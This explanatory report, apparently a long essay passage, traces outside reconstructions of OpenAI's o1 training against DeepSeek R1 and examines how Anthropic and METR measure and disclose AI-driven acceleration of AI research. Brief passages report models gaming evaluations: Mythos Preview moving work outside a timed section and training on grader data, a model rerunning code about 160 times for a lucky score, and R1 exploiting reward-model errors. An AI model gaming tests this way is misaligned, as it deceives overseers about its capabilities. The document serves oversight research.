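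OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try a different approach when one failed. OpenAI did not say how it scored attempts during training, whether it used a search algorithm, which problems it trained on or how large the model was. In October three of its researchers gave a talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), whose published summary is similarly general.

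Users could not see the raw chain of thought either, only a model-written summary. OpenAI said it might one day want to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating someone. This meant it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning that might be unacceptable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their models on o1's reasoning. He objected that developers could no longer see how the model had handled their prompts.

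By hiding the reasoning, OpenAI also withheld the best evidence about the method. Outsiders could still read a few complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning, which OpenAI included in the announcement.

### What outsiders guessed

In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, one of the most thorough attempts to reconstruct o1's method. They divided the problem into four parts: giving the model some basic reasoning habits, designing the reward, searching for good solutions, and learning from them. They labelled their guesses about o1 as speculation.

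For mathematics and coding, they thought OpenAI had probably used process rewards, because a long solution gives the model many chances to go wrong. They also expected the training to include search, because repeated attempts seemed inefficient when the model had to write thousands of words before its answer was checked.

One candidate was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in its Go-playing program AlphaGo. Applied to mathematics, it treats each partial solution as a position in a game. The algorithm chooses a branch based on how promising it looks and how rarely it has been tried, then adds possible next steps. It estimates how likely the new position is to lead to a correct answer, often with a separate value model, and updates its estimates for every earlier step on that branch. After many rounds, it chooses the step it has explored most. The language model then trains on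 the solutions the search found.

Zeng and colleagues instead guessed that o1 answers questions by writing one long chain of thought and revising it along the way, without a tree search or an outside scorer. They based this partly on OpenAI's examples, which looked like a single line of reasoning with corrections, and partly on evidence that searching heavily against a reward model can make answers worse.

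Other teams had similar ideas. Zeng and colleagues list ten entries from projects that tried to reproduce o1. Six of them trained a model using rewards, and five of those six used tree search, either in training or when answering. Only two of the ten used PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and both combined it with process rewards rather than a simple check of the final answer.

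OpenAI's publicity may have encouraged the interest in search. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the page for a podcast interview, calls o1 the most general combination so far of language models and "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning". AlphaGo is known for both reinforcement learning and tree search, and the comparison leaves unclear whether o1 used both.

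### DeepSeek's simpler method

Zeng and colleagues had left an early DeepSeek reasoning model out of their comparison because the company had not disclosed its techniques. It did so the following month in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and learned to reason entirely by reinforcement learning:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
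2. A program checked whether each final answer was correct, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. It also checked that the model had put its reasoning in the right place.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15.
4. It made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step uses a short formula:

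*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

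During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this behavior. DeepSeek built R1 with additional stages, including training on selected examples, to make the reasoning more readable and the model more useful for other tasks.

| Test | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
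|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but was weaker in science and factual knowledge.

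DeepSeek had also tried the two techniques that many outsiders favoured. It found process rewards difficult to use because the intermediate steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. The model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model took a lot of resources. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which process rewards give more feedback but are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

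DeepSeek's attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search failed for different reasons. Text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, so DeepSeek limited the number of branches, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to judge unfinished reasoning, and that model was hard to train.

| | Zeng and colleagues' guess about o1 | R1 | What OpenAI said about o1 |
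|---|---|---|---|
| Main training method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Reward for mathematics and coding | A score for each step | A check of the final answer | Nothing |
| Finding solutions during training | Best-of-N or tree search | Mostly plain sampling | Nothing |
| Answering a question | One chain of thought with revisions | One chain of thought with revisions | A chain of thought that corrects mistakes |

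If R1 is a good guide to o1, outsiders guessed correctly where OpenAI had given evidence and incorrectly where they had to rely on the research literature. That literature was full of process rewards and tree search because those were interesting to publish. R1's simpler method also used published parts, but outsiders could not tell which parts of the literature mattered. DeepSeek had described the training algorithm in 2024, and Zeng and colleagues mention it as a way to save memory.

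University researchers might also have tried the simple method and given up. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The method worked well at 32 billion parameters and above, and R1's base model has 671 billion.

### Whether OpenAI did the same

R1 shows that one simple method is enough to reach roughly o1's level, but not that OpenAI used that method. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures with other approaches did not mean those approaches could not work, and later research supports this. *DeepSearch* (2025) built Monte Carlo tree search into the training of a small reasoning model. After 50 further training steps, the model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 61.78% after 325 further steps of ordinary training.

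Similar scores are also poor evidence that two systems use the same method. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and R1 on two mathematics tests when it used process rewards and a search method chosen for the task. A reader who saw only those scores could not tell which system relied on search.

R1 should still have changed outsiders' estimates. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI had used plain reinforcement learning with checks of the final answer. The method would certainly work if OpenAI had used it, and might still have had a 50% chance of working if OpenAI had used something else. Evidence that it works therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the estimate from 30% to 46%.

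In January 2025, Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement makes a close resemblance more likely, but he did not say which ideas he meant.

The comparison would be less informative if DeepSeek had copied o1 by training on its answers (distillation). Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of this. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train its base model on OpenAI's output, though some of the web pages it collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The AI researcher Huan Sun calls the company's rebuttal convincing in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing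 AI models, could not rule out copying but thought other labs' replications showed the method probably worked without it.

DeepSeek also tested the method on a mathematics model released in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for its standard version. That is far below R1's score, but it shows that the method can improve reasoning without data from o1.

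### Direction, recipe and timing

By the summer of 2024, a careful reader could have predicted from the earlier papers that OpenAI would release a model that was much better at mathematics, used reinforcement learning, and spent more computation on each answer. The reports about Q* made all three predictions more likely. A reader who followed only pretraining would have missed the change, since OpenAI's pretraining improved little in these years.

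The size of the improvement was much harder to foresee. In 2023 OpenAI needed up to 1,860 solutions per problem to reach 78.2% on a sample of the MATH benchmark, while o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt. Snell and colleagues had found that extra computation barely helped with the hardest questions, but their model had not had reinforcement learning on o1's scale. Outsiders extrapolating from either paper would have underestimated the improvement.

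The papers also revealed almost nothing about timing. "Let's Verify Step by Step" named the next step, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI was about to start on it or had already finished. Press reports were more informative. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed Q* to Strawberry, and Metz (2024) reported on the day of the launch that Strawberry was o1. If the accounts of Q* are right, staff were watching demonstrations at least ten months before the public could use o1-preview. The system they saw was probably much weaker than o1-preview, so this lag applies to the idea rather than the finished model.

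DeepSeek published its method about 14 months after the reports on Q*, but only four months after OpenAI announced o1. Once rivals knew that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, they had a much better reason to keep trying it.

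## System cards and risk reports as evidence of AI-driven research

Outsiders could test their guesses about o1 because DeepSeek published a working method and OpenAI sold access to o1. They can't similarly check how fast a lab's research is going, or how much the lab's own AI systems contribute to that speed. A model that speeds up research helps its developers build the next model sooner, so progress could accelerate before anyone outside noticed. Labs now discuss AI's contribution to their research in system cards and risk reports, and Anthropic has published the longest series of figures.

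Anthropic publishes system cards and risk reports because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under version 3.1, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic describes as roughly two years of progress in one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring people and buying chips, its AI R&D acceleration would be 2, but no model would have crossed the threshold.

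### Tests that the models have outgrown

For several generations, Anthropic gave each new model a set of automated research tasks, such as making code run faster on AI chips, and estimated how many hours an expert would need to match a given score. Failing the tasks could rule out danger because it meant the model lacked skills it would need for real research, but a model that passed might still be a poor researcher.

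Claude Opus 4.5 already scored near the top of the scale in November 2025. When Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the tasks no longer gave any evidence that a model was below the threshold, and it reported some of the scores only for comparison.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Worth about 40 hours of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code for AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× |
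| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% |

Anthropic also writes that recent models beat the top human threshold on every task, although they fall short on the compiler.

The scores depend on the tools a model is given as well as on the model itself. With an experimental set of tools, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task instead of 190×, beating Mythos Preview's score with the standard tools. Mythos Preview also found new ways to cheat. In a test of speeding up model training, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs, but a lab that missed one would overstate the model's research ability.

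An outside partner ran a test closer to real research. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution involved five insights. The model found four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do as much. The model had little time for experiments and might have done better with more. But the result probably overstates the model's research ability, because the problem had a clear score and quick feedback, which most research problems lack.

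METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the research abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model did substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The tests can now detect improvement, but they give little indication of how close a model is to full automation.

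### Asking the staff

Anthropic has therefore relied more on its employees' opinions. In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) reported that heavy users of the model estimated a median productivity gain of two times and a mean gain of more than three times. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate was about four times, compared with using no AI.

This last figure came from an opt-in Slack poll that 130 people answered. They chose from a list of options, and the poll gave a gain of 1.25 times as an example, which could have pulled the answers down. People who like the model may have been keener to respond, which would have pushed the answers up. Anthropic cautioned in its next card that quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to be reliable, partly because employees now do different work than they did with weaker models. Someone who uses a model to make ten charts they would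 not otherwise have made can honestly report a huge gain that barely affects the research.

Developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

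The trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff in 2026, because the models were much weaker and many of the developers had little practice with the tools. In follow-up data that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the true gains were larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. AI probably speeds people up now. But in the first trial, developers' own estimates of the speedup differed from the measured effect by almost 40 percentage points, and nobody has published a similar check on Anthropic's researchers.

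### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Because most of its tests had become too easy for the models, it based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

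In a May 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

Much of the trouble came from one survey question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low", they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

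Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and wrote that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated in the Risk Report that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which means it had counted a missing answer as a no. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an accurate summary would have said that one participant gave no direct answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

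One answer out of 16 would hardly have changed the conclusion. The selective follow-up is more worrying, because Anthropic questioned only respondents whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had underestimated the model was not asked to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five respondents it questioned, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

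The wording also pointed towards a particular answer. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the stricter safety level that a dangerous result would trigger, and told employees that their answers were a main input in deciding whether that level applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned that employees probably can't judge how much better a model would become with improved tools, especially if they have spent little time with it.

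METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument did not rule out a model greatly speeding up AI progress without replacing all of the company's researchers. Research might go much faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. METR also thought the proxy assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it, since automation might arrive in a different order in biology or cybersecurity.

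METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR had also seen unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. This material lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for it to accept the conclusion without the outside evidence.

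Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. METR also wrote a second version that took into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make, such as acknowledging the missing answer. It delivered both versions on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a better model that the review did not cover.

METR recommended that the survey include an answer option for a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and details of how long participants had used the model. It suggested tracking spending on research inputs and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing power a lab needs to reach a given result. Either measure could reveal an acceleration earlier than opinions would.

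### A card for a model that few could use

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, mainly so they could secure their software before others could use similar models to attack it. It still published a full system card, so most outsiders could read about the company's best model but could not use it or gather the kind of evidence that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

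In the card, Anthropic introduced a new way to look for acceleration. It plotted the AECI scores of its best models over time and fitted two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace | Slope ratio |
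|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | About 4.3 |

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and these two gave the lowest and highest ratios. The range is wide because few models set a new high, so the later line has very little data. The result also depends heavily on the release date. On the chart, Mythos Preview is roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier, a pace of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the pace would have been 24 points a year.

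Most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview and did little to narrow the estimate of its score, which adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic found that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods, but still thought its models' capabilities had begun to rise faster.

Someone who followed only the models on general sale would have missed this jump. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was back on the old trend. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 confirmed that this model did not advance the frontier either. R&D World reports the card's AECI scores as 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview, and notes that Anthropic used a small subset of the data. Claude Fable 5, a general-access model in the Mythos class, followed only in June, some two months after the Mythos Preview card disclosed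 the jump.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace. The most direct was that the people behind the advances told Anthropic in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic admitted that this was the claim it could least substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. The interviews are also another form of self-report, although AI's contribution to a specific discovery should be easier to judge than its effect on productivity in general.

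A second reason was that any contribution AI made to Mythos Preview came from earlier models. That is correct, but it also means that the chart can't rule out that Mythos Preview speeds up research, because that effect would appear only in the scores of later models. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

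Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and sometimes the model had carried out a human's plan. Anthropic noted that it had followed up only the positive claims, so its count would miss contributions that nobody noticed.

The fourth reason concerns the survey figure of four times, and depends on how much faster research goes when the researchers do.

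Anthropic based its final judgement mainly on the view of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, rather than on any of these. From observing work at the company, the officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic supported this with examples of failures. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. These examples show real weaknesses, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate the model's limits, so readers can't tell how often such failures happen.

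Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, though it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did. The answers were similar to the initial ones for Opus 4.6, when five of 16 employees did not say replacement was unlikely. If the two surveys are comparable, their results barely differed even though the two models' scores on the index are far apart. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model".

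### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in researcher productivity less than doubles the pace of overall AI progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Progress speeds up less than productivity because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power, and because good ideas become harder to find.

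A simple formula shows what this implies:

*progress factor = productivity factor ^ elasticity*

If doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain, the elasticity is about 0.19. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by only about 1.3 times, and the threshold is a long way off. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. That implies an elasticity of about 0.4, so a 5.6-fold gain would be enough to double progress.

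Even if the survey were accurate, the threshold could be very close or very far away. Anthropic did not show in the card how it estimated the elasticity, so outsiders would find it hard to settle the disagreement. The survey figure also covers only some of what researchers do. If it describes their main projects but not planning or coordination, the overall gain is less than four times.

### A single acceleration factor

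In most of its 2026 system cards, Anthropic gave a yes-or-no conclusion about AI-driven acceleration. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated more narrowly that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That statement would be true of a lab that AI had sped up 1.1×, 1.9×, or briefly 2×.

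Anthropic's estimates of the speedup have reportedly reached at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card. Both are consistent with its statement that it had not reached a sustained doubling. If 1.7 describes the lab's overall pace, a six-month publication lag hides about ten months of progress at the old pace.

But readers need to know which two rates of progress such a factor compares. Suppose a lab's index score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 25.5, an acceleration factor of 1.7. If extra staff and chips alone would have raised the pace to 20 points a year, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.3. The lab could publish either number as its acceleration, but Anthropic's threshold applies only to the smaller one.

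The baseline can also change. If the lab kept gaining 25.5 points a year but began comparing itself with the previous year, its reported acceleration would fall to 1. And "at least 1.5" has no upper limit, so a reader who remembers it as 1.5 will tend to underestimate the pace.

Outside reviews confirm less than they seem to. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, though it also ran a few tests itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model then called METR's findings consistent with its own. Two assessments that draw on the same data are likely to agree even if the data are misleading, so the two aren't independent evidence.

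METR drafts the summaries that appear in Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic can edit them, and METR approves the final text. The summaries can be out of date by the time they appear. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 by 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. By then it had completed a separate assessment with far more access. The published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

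### What OpenAI and Google report

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable acceleration factor in its system cards. Both companies set a threshold for AI research in their safety policies, and report test results and whether a model has reached that threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model reaches the lower level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of the higher level is that OpenAI achieves a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. To apply that test, OpenAI has to estimate something like an acceleration factor, so it may well have figures it doesn't publish. The test is much more demanding than Anthropic's because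 it requires a fivefold acceleration rather than a doubling.

A criterion in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, is whether AI has made progress "substantially" faster than its historical rate, but the framework does not specify how much faster. Google has supported its conclusions partly with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR designed. Such tests have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's.

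OpenAI has answered some questions privately. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the company updated its answers to a risk questionnaire and gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

Comparing the labs' documents provides only weak evidence that Anthropic's research has accelerated while its rivals' has not. The comparison relies on OpenAI's and Google's silence, and neither company has a record of publishing figures on research acceleration when it had them.

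### What the law makes public

Three sets of rules now require labs to disclose some of this, though none of them requires a lab to publish an acceleration factor.

| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents |
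| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

California's transparency act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. They may redact the text to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

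The law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from an AI system that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Doubling a lab's research speed does not by itself meet this definition. The law largely lets the lab decide whether to assess the acceleration as part of another risk.

The EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, is a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that a lab should consider when assessing risks. But signatories send the detailed model report to the European Commission's AI Office, and they have to publish a summary only as far as it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive details.

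New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it will probably add more enforcement than new information for the public.

Outsiders would learn the most about AI-driven research from documents on labs' internal use of their models, since a lab can use a model to speed up its work before releasing it to customers. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries, so journalists and researchers cannot use it to request them.

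## METR inside Anthropic: the public record compared with the private one

Outsiders can rarely compare what a lab published with what it knew at the time. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is an exception, because Anthropic gave METR the private version and a large amount of internal data. On 5 November METR published two documents, one about the pace of Anthropic's research and one about the Risk Report's section on automated research.

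### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw figures from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company, and forecasts for a future model.

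Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on redacted material. If METR reported such a dependence, readers would know that Anthropic had withheld relevant evidence, whereas they usually can't tell whether a silent lab has any.

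Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a different part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, and it redacted nothing. In November it redacted a great deal, but the November team had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to protect, so the difference doesn't mean Anthropic had become more secretive. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to judge how open a lab is, because a lab that shows an assessor nothing sensitive will have nothing to redact.

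### Two versions of the August Risk Report

Anthropic published its report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it did not plan to sell, and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

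Anthropic also wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. In the public version, the company acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI in its own research, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

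The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, but it was nearly useless for working out how fast the research was going, because it would have been just as true of a factor of 1.3. A reader who guessed the midpoint, 1.5, would have missed about half of the extra speed that 1.97 implies. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

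Anthropic could have published the estimate with the caveat it gave in private, that it expected any error to be on the high side, even if it was worried that a figure of almost 2 would produce headlines saying it had reached 2. Confidentiality is not a very good explanation either. By November Anthropic was letting METR publish both the 1.97 and the private wording, and it is hard to see how either could have helped a rival build a better model in August.

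At the time, outsiders had no way to tell that a less confident version of this sentence existed. Mowshowitz read the public version closely in *Anthropic Risk Report* and found it moderately reassuring overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". On automated research, Anthropic had left out how close it was to a threshold it had set itself, though it had not hidden a disaster.

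### The early-warning threshold

The line is in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for crossing it:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
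2. The change is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

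With an estimate so close to the threshold, even modest uncertainty leaves a large chance of having crossed it. If the best estimate is 1.95, for example, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 43% chance that the true factor is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce this chance, but not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". The policy's wording also makes the first condition slightly easier to meet, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling.

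Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position by November. It told prospective shareholders in its stock market listing documents, published the same week as METR's review, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the published text and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

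METR's review came out almost four months after the report's cut-off date. At twice the old pace, that delay covers as much progress as outsiders used to measure in more than seven months.

### What METR found in November

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR was unsure how far it extends to messier work. Most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion.

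The main evidence that METR could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× | 1.5× to 2.8× (95% interval) |
| The same, with other choices of method | | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4× | |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× | Neither 1.3× nor 3× would surprise METR |

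A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as they had in the previous two. The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method, and other reasonable methods give factors as low as 1.1, or hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement draws on evidence that it could not publish, so a reader who has only the index should be less sure than METR that the pace has doubled. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the least precise.

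METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested. If so, its later progress looks faster than it was, and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the combined figure the less reliable of the two.

### How unreleased models change the trend

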